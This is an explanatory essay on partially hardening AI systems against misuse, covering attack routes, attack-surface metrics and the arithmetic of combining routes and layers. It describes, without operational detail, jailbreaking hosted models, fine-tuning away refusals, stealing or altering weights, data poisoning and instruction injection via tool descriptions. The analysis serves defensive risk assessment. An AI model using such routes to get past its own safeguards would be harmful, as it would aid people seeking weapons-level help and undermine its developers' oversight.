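# Partial hardening of AI systems while other attack routes stay open

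## What partial hardening is and which routes lead into an AI system

Partial hardening means making some ways of attacking or misusing an AI system harder while leaving others unchanged. Suppose a company that sells access to a language model over the internet adds strong filters that block requests for help with biological weapons. It doesn't change its fine-tuning interface, which lets customers train the model further on their own examples, or its security around the model's parameters (the learned numbers that make up the model, also called weights; anyone with a copy can run it). A rival's model, perhaps a little weaker, is also still free to download. Someone blocked by the filters could still try any of these other routes.

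Something close to this happened in May 2025, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 with what it calls Constitutional Classifiers. These are separate language models that read the main model's inputs and outputs and cut off a narrow range of harmful answers. At first they covered only biological weapons, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Unlike in the invented case, Anthropic tightened the security of its model weights at the same time, with more than 100 new controls. It had no say over other companies' models. In a footnote to the policy behind the filters, Anthropic concedes that the safeguards may be unable to pass their tests if untrusted users get unmoderated fine-tuning access or if the weights are released.

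### Gained against what, and against whom

We can't say which routes lead into an AI system until we specify the harm. "Biological misuse" is too vague. "A person with an undergraduate science degree makes and releases a biological weapon with the model's help" is specific enough, and is roughly the harm Anthropic had in mind. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) counts only marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds beyond what attackers could already do without it. Its baseline is a world in which attackers had the sort of tools available in 2023, so a rival's newer downloadable model is part of the danger. If the baseline were everything available today, that model would be part of the background and the company's own contribution would be smaller. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's later risk report, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) approves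 of that report for giving both the absolute risk and the marginal risk with other developers' models taken into account.

An attack route is one distinct way to cause the named harm through a system or by doing something to it. The attack surface is the wider set of all points where an attacker can send something into the system or take something out.

Attackers differ in skill, budget and aim, and Anthropic planned for different attackers on different routes. It designed its filters around people with basic technical training who would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Its protections against theft of the parameters were meant to stop hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations and corporate spies, but not state programmes that target the company specifically or the roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources. A claim that the parameters are secure therefore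 doesn't cover attacks by those state programmes and well-resourced groups.

Hardening a route means making an attack through it take more money, time or skill, or carry a higher risk of getting caught. It seldom closes the route. Hardening is partial when other routes to the same harm bypass the defence. This is different from a defence being imperfect on its own route, as when a filter misses one bad request in fifty, though a defence can have both problems.

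Residual risk is the risk that remains across all routes once the measures are in place. Anthropic's account shows how easily the risk from one route can be mistaken for the total. Anthropic expected that publicly known jailbreaks good enough to matter would be available on one day in five to ten, or less. (A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its developers trained it or set it up to refuse; a universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests.) That estimate covers only one route, and Anthropic gave no number for the others, which it judged individually unlikely.

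How much a biology filter reduces risk depends on the harm and the attacker. Anthropic claims a large reduction in risk from novices who need months of coaching, but concedes that protection is weaker where a small amount of guidance is enough. A state weapons laboratory may never have needed the model. The filter does not stop scammers, because it does not screen for scams. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse in seven areas, including fraud, surveillance and influence operations.

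### The main routes

- Prompting a hosted model. The attacker sends requests as any customer would, and against a guarded model usually needs a jailbreak.
- Fine-tuning a hosted model through an interface. The provider keeps the parameters, but the attacker supplies training examples that wear away the model's refusals. Qi and colleagues did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recounts.
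- Altering an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. The work happens on the attacker's own machine, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards, a point that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, quote from the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report.
- Stealing the parameters of a closed model. A thief can break in through an employee's laptop or a software supplier, among other ways, and then runs the model with no filters around it. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, also describe extraction, in which an attacker imitates a model from its answers to a limited number of queries.
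- Poisoning training data. The attacker plants material where a developer will collect it, so that the finished model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose.
- Injecting instructions into what an agent reads. An agent is a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a mailbox. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, point out that an attacker who can edit only the description of a tool can still add text to the model's input.
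- Using another provider's model. Refusals are not uniform or even fixed: SecureBio (2026), in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*, a biosecurity group's running test of models from ten developers on 542 biology prompts, notes that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days.
- Doing without AI, with textbooks, search engines or a trained accomplice. For some harms this loses the attacker little. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* summarises an analysis of a 2025 laboratory trial in which language models frequently gave novices incorrect advice.

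The filters in the opening case stand in the way of the first route and none of the others. (They could be extended to a fine-tuned copy that the provider still hosts, which is one reason the second route is less hopeless for the defender than the third.)

Anthropic lists seven attack routes for its filtered models. Three use universal jailbreaks that the attacker finds in public, discovers alone or buys. One abuses an exemption granted to trusted customers, two involve stolen parameters, and the last is a series of innocent-looking questions whose answers add up to real help. All seven use Anthropic's model. That scope is reasonable for a company assessing its own product, but an official estimating the likelihood of a biological attack also needs to consider routes that don't involve Anthropic's model.

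Which routes matter depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who wants a weapon can use any route that provides usable instructions, so the availability of substitutes matters a great deal. Substitutes hardly matter when the attacker wants the contents of one company's mailbox, because the mailbox is connected only to that company's agent and downloading a rival's model gives no access to it.

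### Parallel routes and layers

Routes are parallel when an attacker can get in through any one of them. Layers are defences on the same route, and the attacker must get past all of them.

Someone who prompts Claude Opus 4 for weapons advice faces layers of defense: a model trained to refuse, then classifiers on the input and output, then slower monitoring that looks for jailbreaks after the fact. Each layer that works reduces what gets through on that route. A thief with a copy of the parameters can bypass the classifiers and monitoring by running the model elsewhere, and can then undo the training with fine-tuning. Adding another classifier would not hinder this thief. Opening a new parallel route, such as a fine-tuning service, gives attackers another option while the existing layers stay in place and look as strong as before.

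Layers of defense are hard to count because one setting can turn off two that look separate. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes how an internal setting on the platforms that Anthropic's contractors used turned off both the blocking classifiers and the logging needed for review.

A single barrier can also cover several parallel routes if it sits late enough on the path to harm. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) recommends screening at the companies that synthesise DNA and at other points where a digital design could become physical material. An attacker may have got the design from a jailbroken hosted model, an altered open model or a library, but still has to order the DNA. The Commission warns that AI-designed sequences can evade traditional screening, so this layer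 is imperfect too, but it is present on every one of these routes, whereas a filter on one model is absent from most of them. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* calls for this kind of arrangement, with several layers of defence spread over the steps towards a weapon, which adding more filters to one chatbot would not provide.

Parallel routes are also not always independent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment, notes that attackers may use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. An open route can then make a hardened one easier to attack. Wang and Luan collect cases in which one attack makes another easier or harder. Poisoning a model's data can make it easier to tell what the model was trained on, while planting a hidden trigger in a model can make the model harder to copy. The section on adding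 up risks covers how to express such dependence in a formula.

### Three possible answers

The company in the opening question may still have gained something even if attackers switch to another route, because that route may be harder to use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues the opposite about a different measure, keeping parameters private. It reasons that fine-tuning strips safeguards from hosted models as well as downloaded ones, so a rule against releasing weights addresses one route and leaves the underlying weakness in place. Both kinds of model do share that weakness, but hosted models are harder to exploit. A provider can inspect the training examples a customer uploads and close the account, and nobody can do either for a copy on a stranger's computer.

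The filters achieve nothing only if attackers know of another route, can use it, and get about as much out of it. The last condition is doubtful at the frontier. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) assumes attackers have both a weaker open model without guardrails and a stronger closed one with them, and cites evidence that open models had trailed by at least six months. Attackers who relied on the open model would then give up at least six months of progress in capability, though this lag protects nobody if the older model is already good enough to do the harm. Some attackers also seem to keep trying guarded models. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support weapons development, but such a report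 can't show how many others had gone elsewhere.

A second answer is that the filters stop attackers who cannot get around them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users lack the skill or the incentive to strip safeguards from an open-weight model, but that highly motivated attackers remain a concern. Anthropic makes a similar case. When it made its commitment, almost anyone could easily find and use universal jailbreaks, and it set out to end that. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the standard as mainly about attackers with relatively modest resources and expertise.

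How much filters reduce risk depends on which attackers they stop. If filters stop nineteen people in twenty, but the twentieth is the only one who could have carried out the attack, the risk has barely fallen. But a model's help is most useful to people who know least, so the nineteen may include some who could have succeeded only with that help. Getting around a filter and handling a pathogen are also separate skills. A capable biologist may not know how to fine-tune a model, and someone who does may be unable to do the laboratory work. The more rarely one person or group has both skills, the stronger the case for partial hardening.

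The filters could also make matters worse through displacement, the switch to another route, target or time after one has been blocked. The switch leaves the defender worse off only when the new route is more dangerous or harder to see, as when someone leaves a hosted service that keeps records for a private copy that keeps none. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 2* warns that treating ordinary biomedical questions as suspect would push work into less accountable channels. That warning is about legitimate researchers, though, and the article doesn't measure the effect.

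Partial hardening can also leave a developer worse off than no hardening if false confidence leads it to drop other precautions. In one documented case, Anthropic had such false confidence. The contractor platforms ran without the biological classifiers from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, vetted by outside vendors, many of which had weak screening. In February 2026, while the classifiers were still missing, Anthropic published a risk report that rated the risk from its models as very low without considering these platforms. In August it corrected the February rating to low. Its review of the traffic flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, nearly all of them from its own teams or from deliberate testing. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic's confidence was misplaced, but The Next Web's account does not show that it led anyone to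 drop another precaution.

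## How an attack surface is measured

A list of attack routes does not measure how exposed a system is, or how much safer it becomes when one of them closes. Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In the early 2000s, a security group at Microsoft was helping product teams switch off features that attackers might use, and the question came up of how much more secure a product's next version would be than its current one. Howard (2003), a program manager in the group, recalls in *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface* asking a good number of security academics and finding that nobody knew how to answer. Howard settled for the easier question of how much there was to attack.

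He argued that nobody can foresee future flaws, but attackers can't exploit a flaw in a feature that isn't running. Switching off features that most customers don't need therefore protects them even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. The count measures only exposure, so a heavily exposed program may contain no flaws.

### Counting features of Windows

Howard looked through old vulnerabilities in Windows and listed 17 kinds of feature that attackers tended to use. Among them were open sockets (points where a program listens for network traffic), background services, guest accounts and files that anyone may alter. He gave each feature a weight from 0.1 to 1.0 according to the threat it posed, and added up the weights for everything he found on a machine. He compared seven set-ups, some with Microsoft's web server, IIS, and some without:

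| Set-up | Score |
|---|---|
| Windows NT 4 with IIS | 597.9 |
| Windows 2000 (IIS on by default) | 348.9 |
| Windows NT 4 | 316.9 |
| Windows XP | 189.5 |
| Windows Server 2003 with IIS | 188.8 |
| Windows Server 2003 | 173.9 |
| Windows XP with its firewall on | 124.4 |

In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing then set out the full counting rule and added three features, each a way for a web page or an email to run code. The score is the sum of the weights of every instance of every feature. Each open socket adds 1.0. A background service adds 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default and 0.9 if it runs with an administrator's rights, so a service that does both adds 2.1. Among the five set-ups they compared, NT 4 with the web server again scored highest and Server 2003 lowest.

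The scores matched users' experience. Windows 2000 had a better reputation than NT 4, but it came with the web server switched on, and many of its users caught the Code Red or Nimda worm without knowing they were running a web server. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Howard had chosen the features by studying past attacks on Windows, so scores built from them should fit such attacks.

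Microsoft published checklists for securing a machine that runs the web server. Following them cut the score of NT 4 from 598.3 to 395.4 and that of Windows 2000 from 342.2 to 305.1, and the Code Red worm infected neither locked-down set-up. But locked-down NT 4 still scored higher than ordinary Windows 2000, which Code Red did infect. Presumably the checklists closed the route the worm needed, and a total score can't show which routes are closed.

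For a similar reason, Howard and colleagues warned against relying on the total. Two systems can have the same total but quite different weaknesses if one has many instances of one feature and none of another, and the second has the reverse. The researchers preferred to compare counts feature by feature, and only between versions of the same system.

### Entry points, channels and data

Howard's list depends on an expert who remembers past attacks. At Carnegie Mellon University, Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing developed a method intended for developers with little security experience to apply to any program. Their paper *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (2011) starts from the observation that many attacks either send data into a program or take data out of it.

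The analyst begins by listing everything that data passes through. The program's own functions, called methods, are entry points if they receive data from outside and exit points if they send data out. A method that reads a customer's login details is a direct entry point, and a second method that receives those details from it is an indirect entry point. The analyst then lists the channels, such as sockets, that an attacker uses to connect, and the "untrusted data items", which are mostly files that stay on the machine and that both the program and an attacker can use.

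The analyst then divides each item's damage potential by the effort an attacker needs to reach it. A method's damage potential depends on the privilege it runs with, because an attacker who takes over the method gains that privilege. Effort depends on the access rights an attacker must first obtain. Instead of privilege, the analyst uses the protocol for channels and the file type for data items. The analyst chooses the numbers by judgement. If they think one level of privilege allows three times as much damage as another, they give it a number three times as high.

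Finally the analyst adds up the ratios, separately for methods, channels and data:

attack surface = ⟨ Σ damage/effort over methods, Σ damage/effort over channels, Σ damage/effort over data items ⟩

In *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007) chose weights for real mail servers, which this example applies to an invented one. Running as root, the account that controls the whole machine, counts 5 for damage, and running as an ordinary logged-in user counts 3. Effort counts 1 if no login is needed and 3 if one is.

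- Two methods run as root and need no login: 2 × 5/1 = 10.
- Twelve methods run as an ordinary user after login: 12 × 3/3 = 12.
- One socket is open to the internet (1/1) and one only to local users, for whom effort counts 4 (1/4): 1.25.
- Three files are open to anyone (3 × 1/1) and ten only to root, for which effort counts 5 (10 × 1/5): 5.

The result is ⟨22, 1.25, 5⟩. If the developer puts a login in front of the two root methods, each one's contribution falls from 5 to 5/3, and the total for methods drops from 22 to about 15.3. The login makes the root methods harder for an attacker to reach, but an attacker who gets through can still do the same damage.

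### What the formal result covers

Manadhata and Wing also prove that, against the same attacker and in the same surroundings, a program with a larger attack surface allows more potential attacks. They call one surface larger than another if it includes everything on the other and at least one thing more. A potential attack is any sequence of actions in which the program receives something from its surroundings or sends something to them. Every potential attack on the program with the smaller surface also works on the one with the larger surface, and the extra entry point makes at least one more possible. A companion theorem shows that if two programs have the same entry points but one grants more privilege or demands less access, that program allows at least as many potential attacks as the other.

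An attack surface measurement covers possible attacks, defined so broadly that a customer's ordinary login counts as one. It doesn't include how likely those attacks are. Manadhata and Wing deliberately leave out the attacker's skill and resources, so the measurement is the same for an amateur with a borrowed script as for an intelligence agency. A program with more potential attacks than another may still suffer fewer successful ones.

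The theorems also require that the two surfaces match or that one contains the other, as when a developer adds a feature to an existing program. Two rival programs usually have different functions, and neither surface contains the other. Comparing them depends on the sums, which depend on the weights.

### Tests on real programs

Manadhata and colleagues measured two mail servers and two file-transfer servers, each with roughly 26,000 to 34,000 lines of relevant code.

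| Program | Methods | Channels | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier (mail) | 522.00 | 2.25 | 72.13 |
| Cyrus (mail) | 383.60 | 3.25 | 66.50 |
| ProFTPD (file transfer) | 312.99 | 1.00 | 18.90 |
| Wu-FTPD (file transfer) | 392.33 | 1.00 | 17.60 |

(Two of these numbers don't follow from the paper's counts, which give 473.67 for Courier's methods and 322.00 for ProFTPD's. The rankings stay the same.) Of the two mail servers, Cyrus has the smaller attack surface in methods and data, and Courier has the smaller one in channels, so an administrator still has to decide which matters more.

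The team then varied the weights to see whether the rankings for methods would hold. Courier came out larger than Cyrus under almost any weights because it has far more entry and exit points, 239 against 147. The file-transfer servers have 107 and 109, so the weights decided the result. Wu-FTPD looked more exposed when the gaps between the numbers for successive privilege levels were small, and ProFTPD did when they were large. The team advised users to choose middling gaps so that privilege and access rights both affect the outcome, which is sensible but gives no reason to think that middling gaps are correct.

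To check their method, the researchers surveyed 20 experienced Linux administrators. Nineteen agreed that methods and channels belong in the measurement, and 17 agreed that data does. Fourteen accepted the ratio of damage to effort as a sign of how likely attackers are to use something, while four rejected it. Only nine thought that a channel's protocol indicates potential damage, and only nine thought that a file's type does, so the survey was inconclusive on both points.

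They also examined 110 Microsoft security bulletins from January 2004 to February 2006 and recorded 202 observations. All 202 involved a method, 170 a channel and 108 a data item. Microsoft tended to rate a flaw as more severe when the method ran with higher privilege, and less severe when an attacker needed more access to reach it. Both relationships were statistically significant (p < 0.001). But Microsoft based its ratings on its own judgment of how much harm a flaw could do and how hard it was to exploit. The test therefore compares one expert estimate of damage and effort with another, not with records of actual attacks.

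In *A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing (2007) acknowledge that they had not checked any server's score against real attacks. Manadhata and Wing later found that most security patches in open-source programs such as Firefox lowered the score, which links it to flaws but not to attacks. The closest evidence from attacks is anecdotal. The Sasser worm spread through an interface that Windows 2000 and XP left open to everyone, but it did not affect Windows Server 2003, which restricted that interface to local administrators. Despite the limited evidence, Microsoft was regularly measuring attack surfaces during development by 2007, according to the 2007 paper.

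### Finding the surface from crashes

These measurements missed part of the surface because the Carnegie Mellon team had no tool that could follow data from one method to the next, so it left out the file-transfer servers' indirect entry points. Theisen, Herzig and colleagues, in *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces*, worked around this by using crash data. When software crashes, the system can save a stack trace, which lists the functions that led up to the failure. If a user's action caused the crash, outside input can reach the code in the trace. The researchers collected traces from Windows 8, excluded crashes caused by hardware faults, and counted every binary (a compiled program file) that appeared in a trace as part of the attack surface.

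Crashes on customers' machines picked out 48.4% of the binaries, and these contained 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities. Binaries on the attack surface therefore had roughly 19 times as many known vulnerabilities each, on average, as those off it. Vulnerabilities were even more concentrated in the binaries picked out by crashes in the kernel, the core of the operating system. These made up 7.1% of the binaries and contained 40.6% of the known vulnerabilities.

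So exposure does seem to be related to where the flaws are, at least in one operating system. Some of the concentration may reflect where people looked, since code that users reach and crash gets more scrutiny than code that nobody touches. Exposure is also a coarse guide. Half the product is on the attack surface, and when the researchers trained a statistical model to pick out the vulnerable binaries there, it found about 10% of them, compared with 7% when it searched the whole product. A security team can use the result to decide which code to review first, but not to predict which route an attacker will take.

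### Why the sum is a poor measure of risk

Manadhata and Wing compare their sum to the usual formula for risk, which multiplies each event's probability by its consequences. They had no good way to estimate the probability that a given method contains an exploitable flaw, so they set it to 1 for every method. Every route therefore adds to the score, including routes no attacker would bother with. An attacker needs only one route that works, which is the basis of the weakest-link rule that a system is only as secure as its easiest open route.

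The invented mail server described earlier has a method score of 22. Deleting all twelve methods that need a login lowers the score to 10, while requiring a login for the two root methods instead lowers it only to 15.3. Deletion is better by this metric, but it does not hinder an attacker without an account, because the two root methods, the most dangerous part of the server, remain as open as before. Requiring a login for them would at least force that attacker to get an account first.

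Manadhata and Wing give a more extreme example. A system with 1,000 entry points, each with a ratio of 1, scores worse than a system with a single entry point whose ratio is 999, though most people would call the first more secure. They recommend comparing only similar systems, where such extremes shouldn't arise. That is reasonable for two mail servers, but partial hardening tends to produce this kind of lopsided system.

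A good argument for counting entry points, which goes back to Howard, is that defenders don't know where the undiscovered flaws are. Suppose a program has 200 entry points, and each independently has a 1% chance of hiding an exploitable flaw. The program has two flaws on average and about a 13% chance of having none. Removing 100 entry points at random lowers the average to one and raises the chance of having none to about 37%. Each removal reduced the risk, even though most of the removed entry points were harmless and nobody could have said which.

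The reply relies on the defenders not knowing which routes work, so it becomes less convincing as they learn more. Once they know that a particular route works, closing others doesn't help against an attacker who also knows about it and can use it. The company with the biology filters is closer to this position, since it can be fairly sure that fine-tuning erodes a model's refusals. A rival's downloadable model wouldn't be counted at all, because it isn't part of the company's system.

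### When the input is ordinary language

In conventional software, one entry point can also admit any number of hostile inputs, but those inputs often share a feature that a program can check. Howard and colleagues describe a flaw in the Windows component that displays web pages. An embedded object longer than 512 bytes in a page could run an attacker's code. Many different pages could exploit this, through the browser or by email, but all of them needed an object over the limit, so checking the length in the shared component would stop them all.

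Nobody can write a check like that for "asks for help with a biological weapon". The same request can be reworded, translated, put into a story or split into pieces over several days, so blocking one version may do little to stop the others. There are more than 10^1,400 possible messages of 1,000 characters, even using only lower-case letters and spaces. A filter has to classify messages by their meaning, and it will misclassify some of them.

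Counting entry points doesn't measure how a model responds to the text it receives. In the formal model, an entry point counts the same whatever text comes through it. A chat model that refuses dangerous requests therefore has the same score as a copy trained not to refuse them, if the surrounding software is identical. Adding a filter could even raise the score, because the filter also receives text from outside, which makes it an indirect entry point. The theorem about larger surfaces still holds, but it is little use here because a single text box already allows too many potential attacks to count.

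Howard warned that a developer could cheat his count by routing many functions through one point, but he hoped that the profession would not do this. A chat model does it by design and on a larger scale, since translation, programming help and chemistry advice all go through the same text box.

Counting entry points is still somewhat useful for the software around a model, for instance when an assessor lists the tools and mailboxes an agent can use. For the text the model reads, testers have to measure how often particular attacks succeed and how much work they take, and the results cover only the attacks they thought to try.

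## How separate routes add up to one risk

Tests of an AI system usually give a separate result for each attack route, such as seven hours to jailbreak a model by prompting, or a one-in-five chance of stealing its parameters. These results have to be combined to estimate the overall risk. The right way to combine them depends on the attackers, particularly whether they know about the other routes and have time to use them.

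### Adding up costs on an attack tree

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) sets out a method for combining separate attack routes using their costs. An attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it branching out below. In Schneier's example, a thief who wants to open a safe can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or install the safe badly so that it opens easily later. Any one of these is enough, so they meet at an "or" node. To learn the combination by eavesdropping, the thief has to get the owner to say it and be listening at the time. Both steps are necessary, so they meet at an "and" node.

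The analyst assigns a cost to each basic step and works up the tree. The cost of an "or" node is the lowest cost among its routes, and the cost of an "and" node is the sum of the costs of its steps. For the company with the biology filters, prompting, fine-tuning and theft would be branches of an "or" node. Fine-tuning would itself be an "and" node, since the attacker has to get an account, prepare training examples and pass any checks on them.

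Among the attacks on Schneier's safe that need no special equipment, the cheapest is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person enough to raise the necessary bribe to $80,000, the cheapest such attack still costs only $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs to threaten someone instead.

The weakest-link rule follows from the same arithmetic. Call the costs of the routes c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on, from cheapest to dearest, so that the attack costs c₁. If a defender adds an amount h to the cost of any other route, the cheapest one still costs c₁ and the defender has gained nothing. If the defender adds h to the cheapest route, the attacker either pays c₁ + h or switches to the next route for c₂, whichever costs less:

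gain = min(h, c₂ − c₁)

Hardening the cheapest route therefore raises the cost of an attack by at most the difference between that route and the next cheapest. The owner of the safe made a bribe $60,000 more expensive, but the next route cost only $40,000 more than the original bribe, so the last $20,000 of the increase added no protection.

This limit applies only to measures on a single route. If a measure adds h to the cost of a step that every route shares, such as ordering DNA, every route costs h more, and the attacker can't avoid the increase by switching.

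Adding up the cheapest option at each barrier can also give the wrong total when one step helps the attacker past several barriers. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) describes an intruder who has to pass a turnstile and then a locked door. At the turnstile, the intruder can distract the guard for $30 or use a forged badge for $100. At the door, they can follow an employee in for $80 or use a forged badge. The same badge works at both barriers, so the cheapest attack costs $100, but adding the cheaper option at each barrier gives $30 + $80 = $110. Similarly, an attacker finds a universal jailbreak once and uses it for every question, so multiplying the effort of finding it by the number of questions would greatly overstate the effort the attack takes. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg,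 Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) proves that even finding the smallest set of steps that succeeds is computationally hard on large trees with many shared steps.

Some resources, such as skill, don't add up the way money does. To find the least skill an attacker needs, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues take the hardest step at an "and" node, assuming that anyone who can do it can do the others. By this measure, making a jailbreak harder doesn't raise the skill an attacker needs as long as handling the pathogen is still harder. However, the measure puts separate skills, such as laboratory work and jailbreaking, on one scale.

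### Combining chances of success

Sometimes an analyst has estimates of how likely each attack is to succeed but no good figures for what it costs. Suppose three routes have success probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1.

An attacker who knows these odds and can try only once will take the best route, so the risk equals the highest of them, 0.5. *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs* (Abdallah, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2020) uses this rule for networks in which an intruder moves from one machine to the next. It defines a machine's vulnerability as the highest success probability among all paths that lead to it. The intruder gets only one path because the defenders detect and remove anyone who fails at any step.

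An attacker who loses nothing by failing can try all three. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds follows the union rule:

1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.64

The union rule also fits three people who each try a different route, if the question is whether any of them gets in.

An attacker who can't tell a good route from a bad one picks at random. Their chance of success is the average across the routes, about 0.27.

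The table shows what each of these attackers can achieve after the defender makes one route ten times less likely to succeed.

| Attacker | Before | Best route cut from 0.5 to 0.05 | Worst route cut from 0.1 to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the odds, one try | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Tries all three routes | 0.64 | 0.316 | 0.604 |
| Picks one at random | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

Only the attacker in the top row follows the weakest-link rule. Hardening the worst route does nothing against that attacker but helps a little against the other two. Hardening the best route helps against all three by roughly similar proportions.

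*The Impact of Network Design Interventions on CPS Security* (Oruganti, Naghizadeh and Ahmed, 2021) shows how much the top row simplifies the analysis. In its model, an analyst can replace any set of parallel paths between the same two points with the most damaging path and get the same answer. Adding a safeguard that the attacker must also pass lowers the expected loss, provided that losing the safeguard itself does little damage. Adding another way in, such as Wi-Fi on a device that already has Bluetooth, raises the expected loss. These results assume that the attacker has perfect information and moves after the defender.

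The union rule also depends on an assumption, namely that the attempts are independent. If general competence decides everything, someone who fails at the easiest route will fail at the others too, and the chance of at least one success is only 0.5. At the other extreme, each route might work only for people who fail at the other two, and the chance would then be the sum, 0.8. The exact formula uses the chance of success at each route given what happened before:

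1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂ after failing at route 1) × (1 − p₃ after failing at routes 1 and 2)

If people who fail at the first route have only a 0.1 chance of succeeding at the second and a 0.05 chance at the third, the overall chance of success is 0.57 instead of 0.64.

Dependence also arises when attackers practise on an open-weight model before they attack a similar hosted one. Suppose filters have cut the success rate of prompting to 0.05, but practice raises it to 0.15. The chance that at least one of the three attempts succeeds then rises from 0.316 to 0.388. An analyst who tests each route separately would miss this extra risk.

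### Multiplying through layers

The chance of passing every layer on one route is calculated by multiplying the chances of passing each layer. If a harmful request has a 0.1 chance of passing an input filter and a 0.1 chance of passing an output filter, its chance of passing both is 0.01. This rule applies to an attacker who is confined to one route and gets one attempt.

The simple product also assumes that the two filters fail independently. The 0.1 for the output filter has to hold for requests that have already passed the input filter, and those may be unusually good at getting past filters. If half of them also pass the output filter, the combined chance is 0.05, five times the simple product.

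The difference between independent and correlated failures grows with more layers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each have a one in ten chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, the chance is still one in ten, and the other nine techniques add nothing. Dung and Mai then compare seven techniques for making AI systems behave safely and tentatively conclude that many of them would fail under the same conditions. Their analysis is theoretical and doesn't cover misuse filters, so it gives no figure for the correlation between an input filter and an output filter.

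The problem may be growing, because *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that, across many pairs of models, errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. A developer that builds both its filters from closely related models would be wise to test them together before multiplying their miss rates. It might also do better with a weaker second filter of a different kind. In the example above, an independent second filter that misses 20% of harmful requests would lower the chance that both filters miss a request to 0.02, compared with 0.05 for the correlated filter that misses 10% on its own.

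Repeated attempts complicate the product rule further. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Sending the same message 100 times doesn't give 100 independent attempts, because a filter that blocks it once will usually block it again.

To assess a whole system, the analyst first multiplies the attacker's chances of getting past each layer on a route, then takes the maximum or the union across routes. One new layer would cut prompting's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.05, as in the table, if it independently stopped nine attacks in ten. A second layer of the same quality would cut it to 0.005. The risk from an attacker who tries everything would fall only from 0.316 to 0.284, and the best single route would still have a 0.2 chance of success.

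### Many attackers with different amounts of time

These rules describe one attacker, or a few identical ones. A popular hosted model has a whole population of would-be attackers.

In an invented population, 900 novices will each spend up to 2 hours trying to get a model's help, and 100 skilled attackers will each spend up to 40 hours. A novice who gets help has a 1% chance of causing a serious harm, and a skilled attacker who gets help has a 10% chance. If they all get help, the novices cause 9 expected harms and the skilled attackers cause 10, or 19 in total.

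The developer then hardens the model, and the time needed to jailbreak it by prompting rises from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Real models have shown improvements of this size. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the safeguards of leading models, describes a 40-fold increase in the time experts needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse between two models released six months apart. The talk *State of Jailbreaks* also compares two models released six months apart. One took about 10 minutes to jailbreak, using an attack that was already public, and the other took over seven hours.

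Assume that everyone knows about the routes and takes the most useful one they have time for. Suppose the only substitute, perhaps a downloadable model that needs some work, takes 5 hours. The novices have time for neither route and drop out. The skilled attackers have time for both and cause as much harm as before. Total harm falls by 47%, from 19 to 10.

Suppose instead that the substitute takes 1 hour and is 60% as useful to the novices as the original model. They switch to it and cause 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 expected harms. The skilled attackers stay with the hardened model, since they can easily spare 7 hours. Total expected harm falls by only 19%, to 15.4.

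Other assumptions give other results:

| After hardening | Novices | Skilled | Total | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute takes 5 hours | 0 | 10 | 10 | 47% |
| Same, but a third of novices will spend 6 hours and the substitute is as good as the original | 3 | 10 | 13 | 32% |
| Substitute takes 1 hour and is 60% as useful to novices | 5.4 | 10 | 15.4 | 19% |
| Same, but only half the novices know about it | 2.7 | 10 | 12.7 | 33% |
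| Substitute takes 1 hour and is as good as the original | 9 | 10 | 19 | 0% |

The model and the hardening were the same in every row, so a jailbreaking test alone can't show how much harm a measure prevents. With the 5-hour substitute, most of the hardening was also unnecessary, because the 2-hour novices would have dropped out if jailbreaking had taken 3 hours, and the skilled attackers didn't drop out even when it took 7.

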